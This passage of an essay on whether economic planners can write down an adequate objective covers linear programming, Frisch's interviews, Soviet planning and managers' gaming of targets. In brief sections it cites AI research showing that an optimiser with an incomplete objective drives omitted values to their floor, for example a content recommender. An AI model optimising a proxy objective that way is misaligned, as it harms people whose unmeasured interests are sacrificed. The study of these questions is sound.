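| 0 A, 60 B | 114 | **126** | 0 |

With a weight of 1.9, the best plan is 80 A and 20 B, which uses up both inputs. An extra hour of labour would let the planner replace one A with one B, which takes one more hour and the same material. The score would rise by 1.9 − 1, so the shadow price of labour is 0.9. An extra unit of material would let the planner replace one B with two A, which take the same labour. The score would rise by 2 − 1.9, so the shadow price of material is 0.1.

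These prices also prove that no feasible plan can score higher:

$$A + 1.9B = 0.9(A + 2B) + 0.1(A + B) \le 0.9 \times 120 + 0.1 \times 100 = 118.$$

The same reasoning works for linear programs in general. If input prices are high enough that no good is worth more than its inputs cost, the value of all the stocks at those prices is a ceiling on the score. Finding the lowest such ceiling is itself a linear program, called the dual, and its solution gives the shadow prices.

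With a weight of 2.1, a B is worth more than the two A that the same labour could make, so the best plan switches to 0 A and 60 B. Forty units of material go unused, so the shadow price of material falls to 0. An extra hour of labour makes half a B, so it is worth 1.05.

Koopmans lists the conditions that link a best plan to its shadow prices. Every process in use breaks even, no available process would make a profit, leftover inputs have a price of zero and no price is negative. The all-B plan meets all four conditions. A unit of B is worth 2.1 and its inputs cost 2.1, while a unit of A would be worth 1 and cost 1.05. An accountant using these prices would find nothing wrong with the plan, even if people badly needed A.

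The error would also affect investment decisions. Suppose an engineer proposes a method that saves 10 units of material for every extra hour of labour. At the prices for a weight of 1.9, the material saved is worth 1 point and the extra labour 0.9, so the method is worth adopting, but at the prices for a weight of 2.1, the material is worth nothing and the labour 1.05, so it isn't.

### What a wrong objective costs

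If the true weight of B is 1.9 and the planner uses 2.1, it makes only B instead of 80 A and 20 B, but little value is lost. The all-B plan is worth 114, against a possible 118. Many errors would lose nothing, because any weight between 1 and 2 leads to the plan of 80 A and 20 B. In general, the loss from a wrong weight on B is at most the error in the weight times the difference in the quantity of B between the two plans. Here that limit is 0.2 × 40, or 8, and the actual loss is 4. Bigger errors can lose much more. If the true weight were 1.2 and the planner still used 2.1, the all-B plan would be worth 72, against a possible 104.

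Now suppose that A and B are useless without each other, like lamps and batteries, and that the true value of a plan is $\sqrt{AB}$. The plan of 80 A and 20 B is worth 40, close to the maximum of 42.4, but the all-B plan is worth nothing. The same change in the weight, from 1.9 to 2.1, now reduces the value from 40 to zero.

A more accurate weight would not solve this problem. At the truly best plan, 60 A and 30 B, one more B is worth as much as two more A, so the right weight at that point is 2. But with a weight of 2, every plan on the line from 80 A and 20 B to 0 A and 60 B scores 120. The optimizer could return either the best plan or the worthless one, because the formula has no term for how the goods work together.

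Kantorovich's bundles guard against this kind of failure. If planners maximize the number of pairs of one A and one B, they get 40 of each, which is worth 40 under $\sqrt{AB}$ and 116 under the linear formula with a weight of 1.9. Even a badly chosen proportion of ten B to every A still yields about 6 A and 57 B, worth 18 under $\sqrt{AB}$. But bundles treat anything beyond the fixed proportion as worthless, so planners counting pairs would score 80 A and 20 B the same as 20 of each.

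Kantorovich expected errors in the data to average out. He wrote that somebody who picks the larger of two eggs may get a rotten one, but that picking the 500 largest out of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. This is reasonable for crop yields, where the error for one field has little to do with the error for another. But an interaction missing from the objective is a single error that distorts every factory's orders, so it would not average out over a larger economy.

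### Leaving something out

The objective may also omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes, in which a person's utility rises with every attribute. The machine's objective covers only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Resources are limited, so once the machine reaches the edge of what is feasible, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

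If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts. In the two-good economy, an objective that leaves out B leads to 100 A and no B.

How bad this is depends on the floor. If B's true weight is 1.9, leaving it out reduces utility by 18 points out of 118, but under $\sqrt{AB}$ it eliminates all utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem applies, roughly, when changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set.) Under this condition, optimization is guaranteed to end below any given level of utility if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds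 for every incomplete objective whose score rises with each attribute it covers, and for every optimization method that reaches the best score.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only two of these. True utility rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two it includes.

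An economic plan fits some of these assumptions better than others. Leaving river pollution or workers' exhaustion out of the objective is dangerous because both can become severe, whereas no choice of bus colour could do comparable harm. In the model, all attributes compete for resources, but in an economy some improve together, as health does when homes are warmer. A one-year plan can also move only a limited amount of resources. The theorem still gives planners a reason to worry most about omitting things that could get very bad, though it does not show that every omission would ruin a real economy. It also suggests that a more powerful optimizer could make omitting those things more harmful.

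The experience of people who write contracts suggests that writing everything down is unrealistic. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee every case, because drafting is expensive, or because no court could verify the relevant facts. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more. The paper argues that the objectives of AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

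Contracts still work reasonably well because laws and customs fill many of the gaps. A worker whose contract only mentions carrying boxes across a room will walk around a vase that is in the way, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to. Laws and customs also give a planner some protection if people carry out its plans, since a manager might refuse an order to dump dye in a reservoir. But the manager of a factory that makes B sees only that factory's orders, and can't tell from them that the country will have no A.

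### Whose wants count, and in what units?

The example so far treats the economy as having a single consumer. Suppose instead that one household uses only A and another uses only B. The weight on B now represents how much the second household counts. Raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 still loses only 4 points in total, but the first household goes from 80 units to none.

If planners avoid weights by asking people only to rank the options, majority voting may not produce the best option that an optimizer needs. Suppose three households rank a clinic, a school and a bridge. The first household's order is clinic, school, bridge. The second's is school, bridge, clinic, and the third's is bridge, clinic, school. Two of the three households then prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the bridge, and two prefer the bridge to the clinic, so every project loses a majority vote to one of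 the others.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three conditions: if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree; how it ranks two options must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person may always get their way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, and will inevitably conflict with some people's values.

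John Harsanyi, another economist, showed in 1955 what planners could do with information about how strongly people prefer things. He assumed that each person chooses consistently among risky prospects, so that a numerical utility $u_i$ can represent their choices. He also assumed that the planner is consistent in the same way, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody else is. The planner's objective must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, up to a constant:

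$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Utilities of this kind have no natural unit, so multiplying one person's utility by ten describes that person's choices just as well, but it changes the plan unless somebody divides the person's weight by ten. Setting the weights means judging how one person's gain compares with another's, and records of what each person would choose are not enough to do that. Somebody would have to make that judgment even if the planner knew everybody's preferences perfectly, which makes this gap different from the ones Hayek described.

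Markets also weight people by their ability to pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even an ideal market maximises a measure of welfare in which people who start with little have little weight.

An objective is much less sensitive to errors in its weights if each extra unit a household receives adds less utility than the one before. Suppose each household's utility is the square root of what it receives. Equal weights then lead to 80 A and 20 B, and giving the second household a tenth more weight changes this only to about 75 A and 23 B. The earlier jump to 60 B happened because the linear formula gave the eightieth unit of A the same value as the first.

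### What can planners do without learning more?

Some remedies limit the damage from a bad objective without improving the planner's knowledge of what people want. Suppose again that the planner gives B a weight of 2.1, while the true value is $\sqrt{AB}$.

One option is to add minimum guarantees as constraints. If the law requires at least 40 A, the best-scoring plan becomes 40 A and 40 B. The score falls from 126 to 124, and the true value rises from 0 to 40. The guarantee also has a shadow price, since each required unit of A lowers the score by 0.05 points, so the planner can report that the guarantee seems to sacrifice little. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the guarantee raises the minimum level of A, which removes one of the conditions for ruin.

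Guarantees have to be feasible together. Guaranteeing both 100 A and 20 B, for example, would take 140 hours of labour, which is more than there is. Guarantees also take priority over everything in the objective, however much worse the plan then scores on it. Where a guarantee conflicts with the objective, the optimizer supplies exactly the guaranteed minimum, so that minimum has to be enough. Guarantees can't protect something that nobody thought to include, although officials already know about many basic needs.

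Another option is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the planner accepts any plan that scores at least 120. On the line that uses all the labour, every plan from 80 A and 20 B to 0 A and 60 B qualifies. A random choice among these plans has an average true value of about 35, much better than 0. But the worthless plan qualifies too, so satisficing makes disaster less likely without ruling it out. It also gives up real gains whenever the objective is right.

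Contract theory offers some support for holding back in this way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores. A fixed salary can work better. By analogy, an AI system might do better with weaker rewards for what designers can measure if stronger rewards would harm outcomes they can't measure.

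Planners could also stay close to current practice. Suppose the economy makes 60 A and 30 B, and no output may change by more than 10 percent a year. After one year the planner makes 54 A and 33 B, worth 42.2, which is hardly a loss. After ten years of the same mistake, the economy makes about 21 A and 50 B, worth 32. The limit gives people time to notice the problem, but it does not fix the objective. It also preserves whatever is wrong with the present economy. Under a percentage limit, a good that nobody makes today can never enter the plan.

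Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the machine must keep every omitted attribute exactly as it is. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the objective is right about everything it covers. They acknowledge that it is hard to leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. Large changes are also sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, and a failed harvest might similarly justify rearranging much of an economy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a slow and efficient optimizer can keep making improvements if people regularly update its objective to cover what matters most at the time, but this requires new information at every step.

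Kantorovich suggested that if the calculation has left out some practical detail, planners can correct the plan afterwards, because the method also identifies other plans that score almost as well. This remedy suits a tool particularly well. In the example, the optimizer could show that making 60 A and 30 B scores 123 against the maximum of 126, and anyone who knew that the goods were useless separately would choose that plan. This works when people can recognise a bad plan that they failed to rule out in advance. An economy with millions of products would have far too many near-best plans to read, so somebody would have to decide which differences to show.

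## Has anyone managed to write down an economy's objective?

Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian who shared the first Nobel Prize in economics in 1969, believed economists could obtain a country's objective by interviewing the people who govern it. In the 1960s, Soviet economists tried to build an objective into a computer system for their whole economy. Neither effort led a government to plan by a formula, but they met different obstacles.

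### Frisch's interviews

Frisch turned to the problem in the mid-1950s because he thought planning by setting targets was primitive, as Bjerve (1995) recounts in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*. He called the objective a *preference function* and explained how to find one in a lecture of about 1971, *Cooperation between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences* (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings). He wanted the function to capture the preferences of whoever actually makes the decisions, whether "a junta of powerful men or a democratic parliament". A function that captured those preferences correctly could still be inadequate, because the people living under the plan might not accept it.

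The economist starts with a guess at the function, based on general knowledge of the country's politics, and then interviews the politicians to improve it. Next, the economist uses a computer model of the economy to find the best path for the coming years according to the function, and shows it to the politicians. If they say it isn't quite what they want, the economist adjusts the function and computes a new path. This continues until they accept the result or the economist has to tell them politely that they can't have everything they insist on.

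Each interview question asks the politician to compare two packages, each giving values for the same two variables, and say which is better or that they are equally good. Frisch wanted politicians to answer in what he called the "Santa Claus" sense, as if either package would simply be given to them, without thinking about the policies needed to produce it. Otherwise their answers would mix what they want with their theories about the economy, and the theories were supposed to come from the model.

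In October 1970 Frisch tried this on a senior civil servant in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance. The official listed 17 things that mattered, and they used the first five: unemployment, economic growth, regional inequality of income, inflation and the trade balance. Each had a better and a worse bound for the following year. Unemployment could be 10,000 or 23,000, for example, and growth could be 6 percent or 2 percent. The run of questions below uses these bounds, with answers chosen to fit the result that Frisch reported for this pair:

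| Question | Left package | Right package | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | Right |
| 2 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 2% growth | Left |
| 3 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 4% growth | Right |
| 4 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 3% growth | Left |
| 5 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 3.5% growth | Indifferent |

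The first question pairs the better value of each variable with the worse value of the other, and later questions change only one number. The second question has an obvious answer and serves as a check. Each question after that uses the midpoint between the latest value and the most recent value that got the opposite answer, so the range halves every time. At the end, 13,000 more unemployed people just balance an extra 1.5 points of growth, so each additional thousand offsets about 0.115 points.

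Frisch didn't need to ask about every pair of variables. If the weight on each variable depends on that variable alone, the trade-off between unemployment and growth and the trade-off between growth and inequality together imply the one between unemployment and inequality. Five variables then need only four runs. Frisch checked this by asking about unemployment and inequality directly. The direct ratio was 0.675 and the implied one was about 0.72, an agreement he considered fairly good for so few questions. The shortcut doesn't work for goods like lamps and batteries, where the value of one depends on how much of the other there is.

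Frisch wanted the expert to get this information "perhaps without the politicians even being aware of it". He thought a skilled conversation would reveal more than a questionnaire, although he admitted people don't always act as they say they would. He suggested timing the answers with a stopwatch, because people take longer to choose when they are nearly indifferent between the options. Politicians who can't see what a question is for will find it harder to answer strategically, but they also can't object to a weight they don't know they have set, at least until they see a plan based on it.

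### One function for millions of people

In October 1963 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences brought leading economists to the Vatican to discuss planning, and published the proceedings as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965). In *The Vatican Conferences of October 7–13, 1963*, Dupont-Kieffer (2019) calls the meeting a milestone in Frisch's work. Several participants doubted that Frisch could find a preference function worth maximising.

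Maurice Allais, a French economist, argued at the study week that social justice has no objective meaning, and that there are "only the conflicting interests of millions of people". Taking individuals into account would require millions of preference functions, or three billion for the world. He later added that if planners used a single function, some people would have the power to define it according to their own preferences.

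Frisch replied that some authority has to decide in the end, and that nobody had invented any way to steer an economy other than politics. He accepted the political authority, "whatever its nature may be". That is a reasonable starting point for an adviser, but by adopting it he conceded Allais's point that the function would belong to the people in power.

Frisch also conceded that those people disagree among themselves. In his interviews, he had found that a minister of agriculture has different preferences from a minister of education or industry. In a later lecture, he proposed estimating a function for each political party and then having parliament negotiate a compromise. He wanted parliament to spend most of its time on this, and called the usual practice of debating one measure after another "prehistoric". But interviews can't determine how much each party's function should count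 in the compromise. Somebody has to judge that separately, as with the weights in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Can politicians judge the variables?

Allais also asked who could choose values for the variables, given that politicians don't know econometrics. Frisch thought P. C. Mahalanobis, a statistician who worked on India's development plans, was raising a similar doubt. Frisch agreed that a politician shown a model with 450 dependent variables and 31 degrees of freedom would be "entirely lost". But he proposed to ask politicians only very simple questions, one at a time, and said this had worked with leading politicians, including the head of Mahalanobis's government.

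His more technical answer was to distinguish two forms of the preference function, which Frisch (1966) sets out in *Rational price fixing in a socialistic society*. The *gross* form scores outcomes as if Santa Claus delivered them. The *net* form also includes the side effects of bringing an outcome about. In the linear case, the net weight on a variable $h$ that planners can choose freely is

$$p_h = P_h + \sum_j P_j\, r_{jh},$$

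where $P_h$ is its gross weight, $P_j$ is the gross weight on each dependent variable $j$, and $r_{jh}$ is how much $j$ changes when $h$ rises by one unit. Suppose a minister values a unit of road building at 2 points and an extra point of inflation at −3, and each unit of road building adds half a point of inflation. The net weight on road building is 2 − 1.5, or 0.5. The minister has to supply only the 2 and the −3, and the economist's model supplies the rest.

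This division of labour is appealing, but it requires people to value things apart from their consequences, which proved difficult in the 1970 interview. The official's answers implied that improving the trade balance by 123 million kroner was worth giving up a percentage point of growth. At that rate, cutting the trade deficit from its upper bound of 11 billion kroner to its lower bound of 3 billion would be worth 65 points of growth.

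Frisch thought the official was reacting to the very large deficit in the packages he was comparing, which acted like a red warning lamp. Frisch had assumed constant weights, though he knew this was unrealistic over such a wide range. A more flexible formula might fix that. But the trade balance was also a poor choice of variable, because hardly anybody wants a smaller trade deficit for its own sake. Frisch said the ideal was to leave it out and count only its effects on things ordinary people can judge.

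The American economist Robert Dorfman had an approach that asked less of politicians. As Franklin Fisher described it at the study week, Dorfman wanted to show them a particular plan with its shadow prices and see what they would do. Fisher warned that a plan at a corner of the feasible set generally has more than one set of shadow prices, each for a move in a different direction, so the questions put to politicians have to cover the range of prices.

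The earlier plan of 80 A and 20 B shows what he meant. Making one more B would mean giving up two A, while giving up one B would free enough material for one more A. A minister who refuses both exchanges implies that a B is worth between one and two A. With a linear objective, that is enough to confirm the plan, even though nobody has stated an exact weight. A plan for millions of goods would offer far more possible exchanges than any minister could consider, but Dorfman's method at least limits the questions to changes that are available.

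Herman Wold, a Swedish statistician, thought that Allais was dramatizing. He said that nobody expected the function to capture the actual truth, and that the aim was to find workable compromises. That standard is sensible, and close to requiring an objective that is adequate within a margin. But the participants jointly concluded that the tools for finding out a country's objectives were unduly primitive, and that economists had no effective way to determine how a community reconciles fast future growth with high consumption now.

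### Recording preferences or changing them

Tjalling Koopmans pressed Frisch on what happens when the politicians see the results. Frisch at first thought Koopmans was defending politicians' own ideas about how the economy works, and answered that the economist must make the politician "give up his own ideas". He compared the politician to a patient who wants to jump out of a window. The doctor first drags the patient back and gives him an injection, and only then starts to explain why jumping is a bad solution.

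Koopmans clarified that he only wanted policy makers to see what their stated preferences imply when the economist combines them with the model. Frisch agreed, provided that the policy makers saw complete optimal plans.

Seeing such a plan can change what people ask for without changing what they value. A minister who wants 6 percent growth and stable prices may settle for 4 percent after learning that the two conflict. The gross preference function should stay the same, since it does not depend on what is possible. Yet in Frisch's method, the economist revises the function until the politicians accept the plan, and Frisch expected them to accept plans that were not exactly what they wanted. After a few rounds, it is hard to tell whether the function has become more accurate or the politicians have come to accept what the economist keeps showing them.

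Acceptance is also weak evidence that the weights are right, because many different weights can lead to the same plan, as in the two-good economy. A minister could approve a plan based on a badly wrong weight, and the mistake might show only when a change in the stocks made the plan depend on the exact weight.

Frisch's arrangement as a whole is a planner that asks questions, but its computer only calculates. The economist chooses the questions and does any persuading. So a planner can influence the people it asks even if its optimizer has no such purpose, and even if those people are in charge.

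### What Norway used instead

According to Bjerve, who had worked with Frisch, the Norwegian government did not directly use any of Frisch's models to design policy, and nobody used his interviewing techniques. Frisch had guessed many of the figures in his models, often after asking other economists for likely upper and lower limits. Bjerve considered Frisch's attempts at numerical welfare functions "far too ambitious" and his view of party politics too simple.

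Norway did adopt large economic models. One of these, MODIS, which Frisch's work helped to inspire, was ready in time for the 1961 national budget. It calculated most of the national product, total imports and most private consumption from figures for exports, investment and government consumption. The 1974 version covered about 200 commodities and 150 industries, and took about 2,000 variables as given, including those the government controlled. Officials could use it to see a policy's consequences and then judge them for themselves, without a preference function.

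Writing the objective was therefore not the first thing that stopped Frisch. He got usable weights from one civil servant for a handful of variables over one year, though he clearly failed on the trade balance. An objective for a whole economy would have to go much further and cover individual goods and the people who get them. His models also used poor data, but MODIS shows that better data were obtainable.

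The government's lack of interest mattered more, and it may have been partly political. Frisch wanted each party to recognise the consequences of its attitudes and admit them publicly. A party that did so would be telling voters how many jobs it would sacrifice for a point of growth, whereas MODIS let ministers plan without disclosing this.

Economists have continued to work on the problem. Johansen, a long-time associate of Frisch, discussed Frisch's contributions in *Establishing preference functions for macroeconomic decision models* (1974). Works that cite Johansen include Andranik Tangian's methods for building an objective from interviews and a 2024 case study on putting policy makers' preferences into models of Slovenian fiscal policy.

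### Three Soviet objectives

In a 1966 address in Moscow, Frisch sided with Kantorovich, Viktor Novozhilov and Nikolay Fedorenko, who wanted to base official prices on the shadow prices of an optimal plan for the whole economy. He warned that such prices were "only a necessary, but far from a sufficient means" of steering an economy as its leaders intended.

Fedorenko directed the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963, where researchers developed the System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE). According to *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson, 2018), they meant it to be the software of a nationwide computer network. It would gather economic information, compute optimal plans, and use prices and incentives to get enterprises to carry them out. The system needed an objective, and Soviet economists proposed three kinds.

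Kantorovich and Katsenelinboigen worked with targets that the political leadership had fixed, such as the proportions in Kantorovich's bundles. Novozhilov's similar model minimised the labour needed to produce a given list of final goods. Katsenelinboigen later pointed out that the model does not determine how much of each final good to make.

Vasily Nemchinov, who had set up the country's first laboratory for mathematical economics, wanted to build the objective from "rational, scientifically based norms" of consumption. This is plausible for some goods. Nutritionists can say roughly how much protein people need, and doctors can say how warm a home should be. But no science can determine how many bicycles a town should have. The norms would also need weights, as the targets in Samothrakis's plan do.

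V. A. Volkonskii preferred an objective based on user demand, with market-like feedback similar to the shortages and surpluses that were to guide Lange's board. This came closest to an adequate objective, since the ends would come from the people concerned. But planners couldn't write it down in advance, because they would have to keep watching what people bought. It would also miss ends that nobody buys individually, and it would let shoppers overrule the leaders' priorities.

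According to Katsenelinboigen, models that compared the utility of different final goods became more common over time, and economists could describe the overall criterion as people's satisfaction. That description gives the planner a goal to maximise but no formula for it.

### Four hundred million norms

Planners also had bad figures on what the economy could produce, so settling the objective would not have been enough. They relied on technical norms for how much of each input a product should take. Ericson puts the number of primary norms at more than 400 million, which he says was too many to take seriously. Officials changed the norms in ways that looked arbitrary to the people who had to follow them, and made some unrealistically optimistic, partly to put pressure on factories. The true requirements kept changing with local conditions in ways the centre couldn't know.

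Other gaps were just as basic. Many ministries produced the same goods, and for many critical products the official balances of supply and use covered only about 60 percent. Organisations grouped products differently, and some counted in roubles while others used physical units. Ericson concludes that manageable, mostly linear models gave "precise, optimal solutions to an incorrect/irrelevant problem".

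The designers had also implicitly assumed that enterprises would report their capacity fully and honestly. Katsenelinboigen objected that a planning theory has to derive honest reporting from people's interests, not assume it. A group led by A. Ia. Lerner tried to design incentives for truthful reports, but Lerner lost his job after saying he wanted to emigrate to Israel, and the work made no significant progress from then on.

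These are failures of knowledge about how to achieve an objective. They would have spoiled the plan under any of the three objectives, though modern records could fix some of them.

### Why Gosplan refused

Ericson reports that Gosplan, the state planning committee, rejected SOFE's optimal plans as at best a series of forecasts, without the "directive" character that a plan needed. Katsenelinboigen traces this distinction between plans and forecasts to the 1930s, when officials insisted that a plan was a law binding on every branch of the economy. It had to express what the leaders intended, whereas a forecast extended past trends.

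Taken literally, the complaint is mistaken, because an optimal plan starts from an objective and need not follow any trend. It makes more sense as a complaint about authority. Somebody in power has to adopt the result of a calculation before it becomes an order. And if the leaders had committed to a formula, it would have determined many decisions they were used to making themselves.

Soviet officials accepted computers, installing almost 4,000 automated management systems between 1966 and 1978, mostly in enterprises, production processes and regional organisations. For its long-range plan to 1990, Gosplan developed an 18-sector model and broke it down into a 260-by-260 product table, but it never integrated the results into a plan. It used mathematical optimization only in preliminary discussions. Small experiments with SOFE's ideas produced the expected results under "hothouse" conditions,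 but they also disrupted the planned economy around them. Administrators shut the experiments down and rejected wider reforms that seemed to threaten their control.

Katsenelinboigen thought mathematical methods appealed to many leaders because they promised a more efficient economy without a change in the political system. Such leaders would have favoured fixed targets over user demand, since fixed targets let them keep choosing the economy's goals. Better economics could not have settled the dispute over the objective, because it was partly about power.

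In *The Growth and Marcescence of the "System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy"* (2019), the published version of this history, Ericson argues that SOFE could never have produced viable reforms, because the task was so difficult and because its recommendations met political opposition. Both explanations seem right. Gosplan's refusal kept the system from being tried, but the missing data would probably have defeated it even if Gosplan had agreed.

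Neither country's experience is therefore good evidence that an adequate objective cannot be written. Frisch never tried to write one detailed enough to run an economy, and the Soviet economists never settled on one. Both governments accepted help in calculating how to reach their goals but chose the goals themselves.

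## What did real planners do when their targets failed?

The Soviet Union had no single formula for planning its economy, but it judged and rewarded factory managers by *success indicators*, which were measured targets such as tonnes of steel or roubles of output. These indicators were proxies for what the planners wanted. When they rose but the output of useful goods didn't, the central planners had to respond. Their response is probably the best historical evidence on whether a planner with a poor objective ends up watching and influencing people.

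### How managers met their targets

The best-known example is a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which showed a factory that had met its tonnage target by making one gigantic nail. Real cases were less extreme. The economic historian Alec Nove reported that factories made sheet steel and paper too thick, and sheet glass too heavy, when plans measured output in tons.

Weight was useless for adding up thousands of different products, so planners set most targets in roubles. But prices were rising, and a factory could have met its target by charging more. From 1928 to 1950 planners therefore valued output in the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998) traces how managers got around this. A new product had no 1926/27 price, so until a reform in 1935 the factory set its own, based on its costs in the first months of production, when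 costs are highest.

Suppose a new pump costs 900 roubles to make at first and 500 once the workers have learned how. The plan still counts it at its "unchanged" price of 900, while an old model that also costs 500 to make counts as 500. A factory can then meet a target of 90,000 roubles with 100 new pumps instead of 180 old ones. Officials approved more than 39,000 "unchanged" prices for 1934 alone. By 1935 heavy industry, which had introduced many new products, reported nearly the same output in "unchanged" prices as in current ones, despite years of inflation.

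Quality suffered as well. Some plants made several grades of a product that all counted at one average price, so the easiest way to meet the target was to make the worst grade. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in the archives of the Stalin era, describes an aircraft factory whose managers were reprimanded for poor work in 1934 and, a few days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan in roubles.

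These managers, none of whom had to lie, illustrate Goodhart's law. As Harrison (2002) states it in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, when somebody uses an indicator to control behaviour, people's responses distort the indicator. The distortion carried over into the national statistics. Official figures put Soviet output in 1987 at 10.8 times its 1950 level, whereas the American Central Intelligence Agency, using a slightly different measure of output, put it at 5.8 times.

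### False accounting

Many managers did lie. Russians called reporting goods that did not exist *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Researchers used to depend on emigrants' memories and censored newspapers for evidence, but *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) uses two sets of formerly secret records. One comes from a crackdown that the government ordered in July 1946. In the four months from October, courts heard 129 cases and convicted 242 of the 249 defendants, sentencing four to death. Summaries survive for 59 of these cases. The other set contains 101 investigations by the Communist Party's control commission between 1943 and 1962. Investigators considered the allegations proven in 88 of them.

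The lies in these files were large. Where the file gives a figure, the median false claim was 22 percent of the plan in the court cases and 16 percent in the party's. (Only 10 court cases and 29 party cases give one.) The methods varied:

- On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in the Urals reported that it had met its August plan, which it actually completed on 15 September. It was then late with the September plan too, but reported 100.3 percent and won third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved, so the director hid the minister's congratulations from them.
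- In 1958 officials in one rural district sent farm representatives to Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns to buy dairy products from shops and warehouses. The farms then sold these to the state as their own produce, so the same butter counted twice.
- In 1960 farms in a Ukrainian district sold the state 2,000 tons of potatoes on paper, for delivery in spring. By spring they had no potatoes left, and had to pay 1.4 million roubles for a default on goods that had earned them 680,000. The plan was officially fulfilled, and the eastern cities went without the potatoes.
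- In the last days of 1960 the leaders of Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished. They lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

Harrison models the manager's choice with two costs. A manager facing a plan of $\pi$ reports real output $x$ plus fictional output $\lambda$, where $x + \lambda = \pi$. Real output takes effort, and lies take favours and risk. The cheapest mix is the one at which a little more of either would cost the same:

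$$C'(x) = L'(\lambda).$$

For example, suppose a manager makes $x$ real units at a marginal cost of $x$ and invents $\lambda$ units at a marginal cost of $9\lambda$. With a plan of 100, the manager makes 90 units and invents 10. Raising the plan to 110 increases both, to 99 and 11. If a bad harvest doubles the marginal cost of real output under the original plan, the manager invents about 18 units. If inspectors instead double the marginal cost of lying, the manager invents about 5, but in this model the manager always invents some output.

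The files contain few small lies. Only 5 of the 39 cases with figures involved less than 4 percent of the plan. Harrison infers that small lies were very common and mostly went undetected, partly because scientists in surveys admit to minor misreporting far more often than to outright fabrication. That is plausible and fits what emigrants said, but it is a guess about cases that nobody recorded.

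The party also gave fairly light punishments to most of the offenders it caught. Nearly all the control commission's cases ended in a reprimand or a demotion. Harrison suggests that when a target was impossible, a lie could suit the leaders too, since it saved them from admitting they had set the target too high.

### The ratchet effect

Planners usually set the next target slightly above the last result, which Russians called planning "from the achieved level". A manager who honestly showed what a factory could produce would then have to produce at least that much every year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

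Suppose a factory can make 120 crates of bicycles in a good year and 110 in a year with a breakdown. Breakdowns happen in years 2 and 4. The first target is 100. The manager earns 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and another 100 for each crate above it. Each year's output becomes the next year's target, except that targets never fall.

| Year | Flat out: target | Output | Bonus | Cautious: target | Output | Bonus |
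|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 3,000 | 100 | 101 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 101 | 102 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 1,000 | 102 | 103 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 103 | 104 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 120 | 120 | 1,000 | 104 | 105 | 1,100 |
| Total | | 580 | 5,000 | | 515 | 5,500 |

The cautious manager earns more for less work, and the country gets 65 fewer crates. After five years, the planners also wrongly believe that the factory's limit is about 105.

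Managers who falsified their reports seem to have been cautious in the same way. Exceeding the plan brought generous rewards, but in the 16 party cases that record the claimed total, the median claim was 100.9 percent of the plan.

Managers also hid capacity by asking for more materials than they needed. Gregory and Harrison quote a supply official in heavy industry who discovered that his plants had fulfilled 102 percent of their programme with only 40 percent of the supplies they had requested. He assumed they were using up stocks from the year before, but that year's report showed 103 percent fulfilment, again with 40 percent of the supplies.

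### More indicators, more orders

One response was to measure more things. If a factory met its output target by wasting steel, planners could add a target for steel use, and then others for costs, quality and labour. Harrison points out that the more controls there were, the harder it was to set them consistently and check them all. Writing the plan also became more elaborate. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, found that the ministry of heavy industry went through 13 stages to prepare its plan for 1934 and 19 for 1939.

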